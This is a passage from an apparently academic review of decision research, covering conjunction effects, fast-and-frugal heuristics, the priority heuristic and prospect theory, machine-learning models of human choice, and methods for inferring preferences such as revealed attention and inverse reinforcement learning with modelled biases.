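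Kahneman and Hertwig then ran three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and reported this "adversarial collaboration" in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They tested the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each student judged a description of Linda, along with one unrelated "filler" description in the first experiment, none in the second and five in the third. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test without fillers on 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women.

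| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers | 2021, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Kahneman suggested afterwards that people read a description more analytically when they see it alone. The 2021 result counts against both men's explanations, because the effect appeared without fillers and was the same size with either wording.

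The effect is less general than the fame of the Linda problem suggests. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, and asked how many men like him are Republicans, or are both Republicans and artists. For James, the effect was absent in the first experiment, appeared with only one wording in the second, and was absent again in 2021. The effect may depend on how much more likely one part of the description seems than the other. In all eight comparisons, counting Linda and James separately, the effect was absent when the estimates for the likely and unlikely parts differed by less than 20. It appeared with only the ambiguous wording when they differed by about 25, and with both wordings when they differed by more than 33. Nobody predicted these thresholds. The estimate for the unlikely part is also used to calculate both the effect and the difference between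 the estimates, so a low value by chance would increase both.

Gigerenzer denies that an experiment with separate groups can reveal an inconsistency, since no participant contradicts herself. It is true that no participant does, but 10 bank tellers cannot include 19 feminist bank tellers, so at least one group's estimates were inaccurate on average. The toolbox researchers cannot easily dismiss this error, because accuracy is their own standard.

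Stating problems like the taxi one in frequencies also helps, though less than early results suggested. Gigerenzer reported that frequencies roughly tripled the share of Bayesian answers, to about 50%. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles and found that an average of 24% of answers were Bayesian with frequencies, against 4% with probabilities.

### Errors when the numbers are on the table

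A game with poker chips avoids the argument about what words mean. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue and eight red. A team of two wins if both players draw blue, one from a bag with the same mix and the other from a bag with eight blue and two red. The single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Marshall and Meins report an earlier study in which 29% of adults backed the team. When the single player's bag had eight blue chips, which gave him an 80% chance, only 9% backed the team.

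In three studies, Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors with chips also tended to make more when judging people like Linda. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not those about chips. The two kinds of error therefore seem related, but they probably don't have a single cause.

The chip results look different under each standard. Dhami and Sunstein would count both wrong answers as departures from the Bayesian model. A researcher who favours resource rationality would ask how much a better answer would have improved people's chances. Backing the team lowered the chance of picking the winner by 4 percentage points in the first game and 64 in the second, and people made the mistake less often in the second. This would fit with people saving their effort for decisions that mattered, but nobody measured the effort. Todd and Gigerenzer reject optimisation even as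 an ideal, because an unattainable ideal makes sound reasoning look flawed. The ideal answer here takes only two multiplications, so their objection is stronger for less tidy decisions.

Better experiments could settle part of the dispute. For example, Kahneman proposed asking participants to mark their reading of "and" on a diagram of overlapping circles. But experiments cannot determine how much an error matters for policy. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer argues that using biases to justify government nudging requires three assumptions: that people's intuitions are systematically biased, that education can hardly correct them, and that the biases do substantial harm. The frequency results count against the second assumption, and wrong answers to the Linda problem are not evidence for the third.

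### Known probabilities and estimated ones

Tversky and Kahneman usually gave participants the probabilities. Hortal reports that Dhami and Sunstein therefore argue that the trade-off between statistical bias and variance cannot be used to defend the answers people gave. They say the trade-off applies only under true uncertainty, which is the main focus of work on the toolbox but not of Tversky and Kahneman's work. But Gigerenzer and Shabnam Mousavi argue in a 2014 article that most real decisions involve uncertainty.

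Both positions leave out the many cases in between. Dhami and colleagues distinguish subjective uncertainty, in which a person must supply the probabilities herself, from true uncertainty, in which she cannot. The bias-variance argument applies whenever someone estimates a quantity from a sample, even if she knows every possible outcome.

The taxi problem shows how far the argument reaches. With the share of blue taxis stated as 15%, a person who ignores it answers 80% when the right answer is 41%, and variance cannot excuse her. Suppose instead that she has to estimate the share from the taxis she has seen, and then applies Bayes' rule. The average squared error of her answer depends on how many she has seen:

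| Taxis seen | Error using her estimate | Error ignoring the share of blue taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.149 |

Ignoring the share is better after two taxis but not after three. A less-is-more effect can therefore occur, but it would justify ignoring the share for very few of the city's residents.

How people learn the probabilities also changes what they choose. In 2004 Hertwig and three colleagues offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. Of those who read this description, 36% took the gamble. Others learned what each option paid by pressing buttons and watching the results, and 88% of them took the gamble. People who sample only a few times often miss rare outcomes. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of disaster has a 48% chance of never seeing one.

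Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed the gap in an analysis of more than 70,000 choices. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error. An estimate of someone's attitude to risk based on gambles described on paper may therefore be a poor guide to how she will treat risks she knows from experience.

### Which tool will she use?

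Dhami and Sunstein also object that the toolbox doesn't predict which heuristic someone will choose, much as Gigerenzer objects to vague labels such as representativeness.

One answer is that people learn which strategy pays. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto's model of 2006 gives each strategy a score, which begins with the person's initial expectation and grows by whatever she earns when she uses the strategy. Her chance of using strategy i next is

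P(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

where q(i) is its score and the sum runs over all her strategies. If take-the-best has a score of 60 and a rule that weighs all the cues has 30, she will use take-the-best two times in three.

Rieskamp and Otto tested the model by asking people which of two companies was more creditworthy and telling them after each choice whether they were right. For one group, take-the-best was the more successful strategy, and for the other, weighing all the cues was. Over many trials, each group moved towards the strategy that worked better for it. The model explains this gradual change, but it does not predict what someone will do when she meets a new kind of problem.

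The other answer is that people weigh accuracy against effort. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson counted the elementary steps in each strategy, such as reading a value or comparing two numbers. They predicted that people short of time would compare options on a few important attributes instead of evaluating each option fully. Their experiments in the 1980s largely confirmed this prediction.

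Lieder and Griffiths developed this idea in 2017 with a model in which a person learns to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. She can then choose sensibly for problems she has never seen. In one test, participants learned two ways of sorting a list, one better for long, jumbled lists and the other for lists already nearly in order. They mostly chose the method that suited the list.

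Some psychologists doubt that people have separate decision rules to choose between. Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed in 2004 that people gather evidence until it passes a threshold. With a low threshold, people behave as if they were using take-the-best, and with a high one, as if they were using a rule that considers every cue. A researcher could test the two views by varying the value of information in small steps. If people have one adjustable process, the amount of information they look up should rise gradually with its value. If they switch between rules, the amount should jump, at least within each individual.

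### Identifying a strategy from choices

To find out which rule someone uses, researchers choose problems on which the candidate rules disagree, as take-the-best and tallying do for Wolfsburg and Dresden. Suppose a woman judges ten such pairs and gives take-the-best's answer eight times. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer's 2003 method assumes that a person follows one strategy throughout and slips at a constant rate of at most 50%. If she uses take-the-best, a slip rate of 20% fits best, and her sequence of answers has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067. If she tallies, she slipped eight times in ten, so the best permitted rate is 50% and the probability is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098. Her answers are therefore about seven times as probable if she uses take-the-best as if she tallies.

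Comparing strategies with people's choices identifies only the best of the strategies that the researcher thought of. Some strategies also give the same answers to every problem, as take-the-best and a linear rule with steeply falling weights can, so choices alone can't show which one a person used. The researcher then has to observe how participants search for information, for example by covering each cue and recording which ones they uncover, or by selling the cues one at a time. A person who buys more cues after finding one that favours a single city has broken take-the-best's stopping rule, even if she gives the answer that take-the-best predicts.

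### How many people take the best?

Bröder (2000) ran four experiments with 210 participants in all. The first ruled out the claim that everyone uses take-the-best. He classified up to 28% of participants as using it in the second and 53% in the third. In the fourth, charging for information led more people to use it.

Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003) also recorded how people searched for information, which participants had to buy before making each prediction. Most were frugal, but only a third always followed take-the-best's rules for searching, stopping and deciding, and many kept buying after they had enough information to decide. In a related study that year, Newell and Shanks found that people followed the heuristic more closely when information cost more.

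Brighton and Gigerenzer note in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012) that the most common justification for heuristics is that they save time and energy. If people ignore information to save effort, they should use more cues when cues are free and easy to see. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch tested this in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing* (2008). When they displayed all the information openly, people very quickly made choices that matched a rule that weighs every cue. When people had to uncover cues one by one, as is usual in these experiments, those under time pressure relied on simpler rules. The laboratory evidence therefore supports effort as a reason for using take-the-best more strongly than it supports the gain in accuracy that Brighton and Gigerenzer emphasise. It does not refute them, because people may have learned to ignore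 cues in environments where doing so improves accuracy.

### Recognition alone, or recognition and knowledge

The recognition heuristic appears to fit people better. In 2002 Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American students to compare the sizes of German cities. When the students had heard of only one of the cities, they chose it about 90% of the time. But someone who recognises a city often knows other things about it that suggest it is large, and using that knowledge would lead to many of the same choices.

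Benjamin Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Rüdiger Pohl (2010) devised a way to separate the two. In a pair with one recognised city, a person relies on recognition alone with probability r. Otherwise she uses what she knows, which gives the correct answer with probability b. How often she chooses the recognised city then depends on whether it is in fact larger:

- if it is larger, r + (1 − r)b
- if it is smaller, r + (1 − r)(1 − b)

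Adding these gives 1 + r, so r is their sum minus 1. Suppose she picks the recognised city 95% of the time when it is larger and 65% of the time when it is smaller, so r is 0.6. If the recognised city is larger in 80% of pairs, she chooses it in 89% of them but relies on recognition alone in only 60%.

Pachur, Bröder and Marewski (2008) tested the recognition heuristic by teaching people facts that counted against the recognised city. After learning three such facts, participants still chose the recognised city in about 85% of judgments. About half the participants chose it however many facts counted against it, while the others took the facts into account.

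### The priority heuristic against prospect theory

For choices between gambles, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) proposed the priority heuristic. With two gambles that can only win money, a person goes through up to three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts each could pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
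2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble less likely to pay its minimum.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The priority heuristic explains a result that expected utility theory cannot. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky found that 86% of people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 Israeli pounds to a 45% chance of 6,000. Yet 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. In both pairs the smaller prize is twice as likely, so someone who maximises expected utility must choose the same prize each time. A person using the priority heuristic first compares the minimum outcomes, which are all zero, and then compares the chances of getting them. In the first pair, the chances of winning nothing are 10% and 55%, so she takes the 3,000. In the second they are 99.8% and 99.9%, which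 are too close to decide the choice, so she takes the larger prize.

Brandstätter and his colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted the majority's choice in 87% of 260 problems, more than prospect theory did with parameters estimated from other data. This figure measures how often the heuristic matched the majority, not how many participants it describes. If three people each disagree with the other two on a different one of three problems, a rule can predict every majority choice without correctly predicting all three choices of any one person.

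The heuristic also works poorly when one gamble is much better on average. Given a choice between £90 for certain and a 1% chance of £1,000, it selects the 1% chance. Its proponents therefore confine it to gambles with fairly similar averages, but a person would first need some way of telling whether the averages are similar.

In *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?* (2008), Glöckner and Betsch used problems for which the priority heuristic and prospect theory make different predictions. They analysed each person's choices, decision times and information search, and all three fitted prospect theory better. The heuristic predicted choices very badly except on problems where its predictions matched those of prospect theory, where it did well. Its earlier success had depended partly on which problems earlier researchers chose.

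Prospect theory's success in such contests does not mean that people calculate with it. Gigerenzer and Todd (2008), in *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, point out that the theory predicts outcomes and that there is no experimental evidence of people carrying out its calculations. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen (2008) recorded which figures people looked at and found that they often moved between a prize and its own probability. People who compare gambles one feature at a time would not be expected to do this, but the finding does not establish that people use any particular formula.

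### Predicting choices with machine learning

Researchers can now compare these theories with programs that learn to predict choices from very large data sets. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on choices they had collected for about 10,000 pairs of gambles. In the most accurate networks, a gamble's value could depend on the alternative. Classical theories, which value each gamble independently, predicted choices less well.

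Psychological theory can still improve predictions of people's choices when data are plentiful. Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) combined machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people rely partly on small mental samples of possible outcomes. They report in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning* that the combination predicted risky choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data.

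Marcel Binz and colleagues studied many kinds of task besides gambles in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They built a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

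Critics doubt that Centaur makes its predictions the way people make choices. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), replaced a task's instructions with a command to always choose the same letter. A person would have obeyed, but in some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' answers well. It may have relied on patterns in their earlier choices rather than on what the task required.

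How people make decisions matters even when a model that ignores the process predicts the outcome well. An economist might say that a baseball player chasing a fly ball runs as if he had calculated where it will land. Gigerenzer and Todd describe evidence that experienced players instead watch the ball and adjust their speed to keep the angle of their gaze roughly constant. Both accounts predict that the player will reach the ball, but only the second predicts that he will catch it while running and that he may be unable to say beforehand where it will come down.

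A model that predicts choices accurately can help researchers measure how much an explicit theory has missed. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by several experts. A second language model suggested that participants counted favourable ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties, which amounts to tallying followed by take-the-best. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and this rule had not, and found that people often followed the most reliable expert against the majority. A model that mixed the two heuristics predicted about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to state. Researchers would still have to record which ratings participants look at, and in what order, to find out whether they actually combine the two heuristics.

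## Recovering preferences by modelling how people decide

Psychologists can often work out which rule someone uses to decide, at least in the laboratory. Some economists and computer scientists argue that an observer who models the rule can recover preferences even from imperfect choices. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) begins with the problem that ordinary choice data mix up what people value with what they perceive. These researchers address it by modelling both and inferring them together.

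### Inferring preferences and procedure together

The observer first writes down a likelihood, the probability of the behaviour he saw under each combination of utilities u, beliefs b and decision rule r. He then inverts it by Bayes' rule:

P(u, b, r | choices) ∝ P(choices | u, b, r) · P(u, b, r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so he rescales the products on the right so that they add up to one. To learn about utilities alone, he adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that share the same utilities.

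A woman views flats A, B and C in that order and chooses A. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 puts the odds at 20 to 1 that her utilities for the flats are 9, 7 and 6 rather than 6, 7 and 9. A second observer thinks she is equally likely to follow that model or to satisfice, taking the first flat worth at least 5 to her.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Probability of A, Boltzmann model | Probability of A, satisficing | Average |
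|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6 | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| 6, 7, 9 | 4.2% | 100% | 52% |

His odds are 92 to 52, or about 1.8 to 1. The two observers' odds move further apart as she repeats the choice. After ten searches in the same order, the first observer's odds have reached ten trillion to 1. The second observer's have fallen to 1.2 to 1, because he is now 92% sure that she satisfices, and a satisficer would have taken A every time, whichever flat she liked best.

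The agent can find out which rule she uses by changing the viewing order. Suppose she has taken A once, and he then shows her C first and A last. If she takes C, the odds are 28 to 1 that she is satisficing, since someone following the Boltzmann model would choose A and then C only 3.5% of the time. His odds on her preferences return to exactly even. If she takes A again, she can't be satisficing with a standard of 5, and the odds that she likes A best rise to about 400 to 1.

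To learn a satisficer's ranking, an observer needs to see her search with a higher standard. If the agent offers to drive her to viewings, they will take her less effort, and she will raise her standard if she is resource-rational. Suppose her standard is now 8 and the viewings are in the original order. She takes A if her utilities for A, B and C are 9, 7 and 6, and C if they are 6, 7 and 9. The observer can then infer which ranking she has from one choice, provided he knows that her standard has risen.

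### Attributes she never considers

With some decision rules, even an observer who knows the rule can't recover all of a person's preferences from her choices. A lexicographic chooser considers attributes one at a time, as take-the-best does with cues, starting with the one she cares about most. Suppose a woman first asks whether a flat allows dogs, then whether it has a balcony, and then whether it has a bath. If only one of two flats allows dogs, she will choose it whether she loves baths or hates them, so her choice contains no information about her preferences for balconies or baths.

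If each flat has each feature with a probability of one half, independently of the others, an observer who watches 80 choices between two flats can expect the following:

| Attribute | Pairs in which she reaches it | Pairs it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs allowed | 80 | 40 |
| Balcony | 40 | 20 |
| Bath | 20 | 10 |

The flats tie on all three features in the remaining ten pairs. With more data, he could learn the order of her attributes and which way she leans on each, but not how many balconies a dog is worth to her. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit all her choices, and so do 100, 10 and 1, since both sets fall steeply enough to match her rule. She may not have any rate at which she would trade one feature for another.

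### Revealed attention

An observer often doesn't know the rule a person follows when deciding. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that he can still infer some of her preferences if he assumes only that she chooses the best option she notices, and that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Then removing an unnoticed option cannot change her choice. So if she chooses x, but switches to something else when an unchosen option y is removed, she must have noticed y and preferred x to it.

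Suppose a woman looks at three flats on a website and picks A. Before she can sign, someone else rents B, and she picks C instead. Her switch shows that she had noticed B and preferred A to it, even though switching looks irrational when she never wanted B. Perhaps B was next door to A and had drawn her attention to that street.

Her choices do not show whether she prefers A or C. She may like C better and have overlooked it the first time, or like A better and have overlooked it the second time. An observer who relied on her choice when only A and C were left would conclude that she prefers C. Masatlioglu and colleagues warn that such welfare judgments can seem compelling but mislead if they ignore how the person chose.

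The assumption is weak and allows only weak conclusions. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) notes that an observer learns about a person's preferences if and only if he sees such a reversal. Perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing, because the person may have noticed only the options she chose. The paper argues that this interpretation is unrealistic in most economic settings, since a person who notices only one option makes no comparison at all.

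An additional assumption can reveal a lot about a satisficer's preferences. If a woman views flats in a fixed order and takes the first that meets a fixed standard, removing a flat she didn't choose never changes her choice, so an observer learns nothing from the removal test. But if he knows that she saw A before she took B, he can infer that A fell short of her standard and that she prefers B to A.

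*A Random Attention Model* (2017) extends the approach to people whose attention varies from day to day. One example is someone who picks a feature at random and ignores every option without it, an idea close to a 1972 theory of Tversky's. The observer doesn't need to know what directs a person's attention. The model requires only that removing an option never makes the person less likely to consider any particular set of the others. Suppose a diner orders risotto on 40% of her visits, but on only 30% after the restaurant drops the curry. Dropping the curry can't have made her less likely to choose risotto from a set of dishes that didn't include it, so such choices account for at most 30% of her earlier visits. On at least 10% of those visits, then, she must have considered both dishes and chosen the risotto, which means that she prefers it to the curry.

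### Inverse reinforcement learning

People also make decisions in sequences, where each step affects what they can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, computes a reward function from such behaviour, given a model of how the person acts on her rewards. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that econometricians had independently developed very similar mathematics.

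Both fields describe a decision as a set of states s, such as positions on a map, and actions a that lead from one state to the next with known probabilities. The long-run value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, δ discounts future rewards, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. The person chooses by the Boltzmann model, with Q in place of utility. The observer guesses a reward function, computes Q, checks how probable the observed actions are given that Q, and adjusts his guess until the fit stops improving. For each guess he has to solve the person's whole planning problem, which can take a lot of computation.

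Inferring a reward function takes more work than learning to copy the behaviour directly, but it lets him predict what people will do in situations for which he has no data. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little over time to show what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

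The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. However, both fields usually assume that people plan rationally apart from random shocks. Under that assumption, a driver who takes a slow road because she doesn't know about the fast one would appear to prefer the slow one.

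### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced the rational planner with one that can be mistaken or give in to temptation. They give the example of a person who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A model that predicts her smoking very well may still be wrong about what she values.

One example uses a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A woman sets off on the shortest path to the café, but turns into a donut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because she would have continued to the café if she preferred vegetarian food, and gone to the other donut shop, which was closer to where she started, if she preferred donuts.

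Evans and colleagues explain it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose that k is 1, each step takes a minute, the café is worth 10 to her and a donut is worth 4. These are the values of her options when she sets out:

| Option | Minutes away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 1.00 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 4 | 0.80 |
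| Café by the short route | 6 | 1.43 |
| Café by a longer route with no donut shop | 8 | 1.11 |

A woman heads for the café by the short route. Four minutes later she is outside the second donut shop. A donut is now worth 4 to her, and the café, still two minutes away, is worth only 3.3, so she goes into the donut shop. If she had foreseen this, she would have taken the longer route, as another woman does in a second example.

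An observer who knows k can use the first woman's path to put limits on how much she values a donut. If a donut were worth more than 5.7 to her, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if it were worth less than 3.3, she would have walked on. She therefore prefers the café, although she ate donuts.

False beliefs could also explain the longer route, which passes the noodle shop. In one version of the scene the shop is closed, so the second woman may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Evans and colleagues therefore inferred utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error together. They took the map and the possible forms of discounting as known, and their data were a few paths they had drawn themselves.

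A model that accounts for temptation can infer that a person probably prefers the option she chose less often. In one test, a person ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café on a third, taking the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as random error.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% said that she preferred the café. With so few judges, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Still, it suggests that people don't simply count choices. Agreement with human judges cannot show that the model is right, because the judges may be wrong too. The researchers wanted a better standard.

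Two other experiments suggest that people consider several explanations, as the model does. In one, 120 people who had already seen the person choose the café rated temptation as the best explanation of her path. In the other, 71 people without this history wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. In both scenes, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three.

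### Learning the biases from data

Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the risk of specifying the wrong ones with the example of a student who begins a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but an observer who explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

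Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, meaning the mapping from a person's rewards to her behaviour, including her errors. If the planner could be any function, no amount of behaviour would determine the rewards, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows her rewards in some of those tasks, or that she plans nearly optimally.

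They tested the idea on 12 simulated characters moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One character planned optimally and five had systematic biases, such as overconfidence or looking only a few steps ahead. The other six were versions of these that also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a character's planning, then adjusted the rewards until the network's plans matched the character's behaviour. They had 8,000 demonstrations for each character, and in one version they knew the rewards for 7,000 of them.

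The table shows how much a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of the optimal character's moves in new layouts that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Reward, average of 12 characters | Reward, optimal character | Moves predicted, optimal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
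| Assume Boltzmann planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Use an exact formula for near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a network loses more by being approximate than it gains by being flexible. They compared it with an exact planning formula, which recovered 98.1% of the available reward from the optimal character. The other results are more favourable to learning. The exact formula did better than the network trained on known rewards for all six characters who made no random errors, but worse for five of the six who did. It recovered only 8.7% of the available reward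 from the character who followed the Boltzmann model.

The fifth row shows why these methods should not be judged by how well they predict moves. The network that made no assumption about how well the character planned predicted moves better than any other method but recovered almost none of the reward. The exact formula predicted moves worst, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered the optimal character's rewards best.

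### Attention, memory and foresight

Researchers have since modelled particular mental limits in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who notice only some of what is on the road. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies people who forget what they have seen. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks are best for measuring such limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers how far ahead people plan.

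| Work | Assumed known | Inferred | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | rewards, the road, the list of possible biases | the strength of each bias in attention | 1,215 simulated drivers |
| Zhu and colleagues | rewards, the maze, the form of forgetting | the rate of forgetting and current beliefs | simulated walks of 100 steps |
| Dubey and colleagues | rewards, the effort of gathering information | planning horizon and memory size | simulated players of a planning game |
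| Kim and colleagues | possible planning depths, one reward function for all of them | the reward function, and planning depth in each situation | 99 people in two simulated road tasks |

Only Kim and colleagues infer what people want. The others take the rewards as given and infer the limits on how people decide. Knowing those limits can still help an observer study preferences. He can measure someone's memory or attention in a game with cash prizes, where he knows what they want, and then use the result to interpret their choices where he doesn't. Shah and colleagues' most successful method worked this way. The approach depends on the person having the same limits in both settings.

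In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a driver decides what to notice before she plans her route. Noticing an object costs her one unit, and a bias λ makes her more or less likely to notice objects of that kind. With everything else fixed, the odds that she notices an object are

exp(benefit of noticing it − 1 + λ)

Suppose a driver's expected result would improve by 5 units if she noticed a patch of ice. The odds are 55 to 1 that she notices it if she has no bias, but about 400 to 1 that she overlooks it if her bias is −10. The researchers drew biases between −50 and 50. If noticing a parked car would improve the result by 100, every driver in that range is practically certain to notice it, so an observer cannot tell their biases apart.

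This explains why, in the first test, which used 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about traffic cones and ice well but biases about parked cars poorly. In a second test, 215 simulated drivers moved through ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving from each driver was enough to recover their biases reliably.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an unusual preference could explain the behaviour without inattention. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and who drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. They then fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to her behaviour, allowing for the possibility that she enjoyed driving on ice. In this case at least, a taste for ice could not reproduce the inattentive driver's behaviour. The fitted driver moved more erratically, sometimes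 missed her destination and largely avoided the second patch.

Zhu and colleagues simulated someone who sees an object in a side room and must then walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At each step, she forgets each sighting with probability θ. When θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, so she lingers and looks several times. When θ is 0.7, she sometimes turns back to check, and when it is 1, she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think she liked the side room in the first two cases and didn't care where she ended up in the third.

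After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of θ was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditions were favourable, since the observer knew exactly how forgetting worked and θ could take only 11 values. Even so, in one example the observer needed many steps to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because both produced similar behaviour.

The researchers then built a simulated assistant that used these estimates. It gave no help to people with good memories, often reminded moderately forgetful people what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people where to go. It could decide what help to give only because it knew that they all wanted to reach the matching end.

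The choice of task can matter as much as the method of inference. In the flat example, someone who follows the Boltzmann model will choose as a satisficer would 36% of the time if she sees the flats in the same order twice, but only 3.5% of the time if the agent reverses the order. Dubey and colleagues choose between tasks by expected information gain, which is how much an observer expects the data to reduce his uncertainty. Their players look for the best path through a branching tree and pay a small fee to uncover the value of each point. The observer tries to infer how many steps ahead a player plans (one, two or three) and how many values she can remember (two or five).

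| Depth of tree | Both limits inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% |

With six possible combinations, the result for the shallowest tree is no better than guessing. In that tree, players with different limits behaved almost identically. Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the information gain quickly. It ranked the four trees correctly, but so did the simple rule of preferring the deepest one. The network inferred both limits correctly in only about half of cases at best.

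Kim and colleagues tested their method on two tasks, in which 52 people crossed a road on foot and 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The method assumes that a person has a single reward function but may look further ahead in some situations than in others. It learns a separate policy for each planning depth, then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched the person's action in episodes left out of the training data.

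| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Allowing foresight to vary improved the predictions, but copying people's behaviour directly predicted it better still. In the overtaking task, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also did better than the model with varying foresight. These results don't decisively count against the model as a way to infer preferences, since Shah and colleagues found that predicting behaviour accurately doesn't always mean inferring rewards accurately.

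People often stood still on the road, but the method did not infer that they liked to wait. The reward function it inferred always favoured stepping forward.

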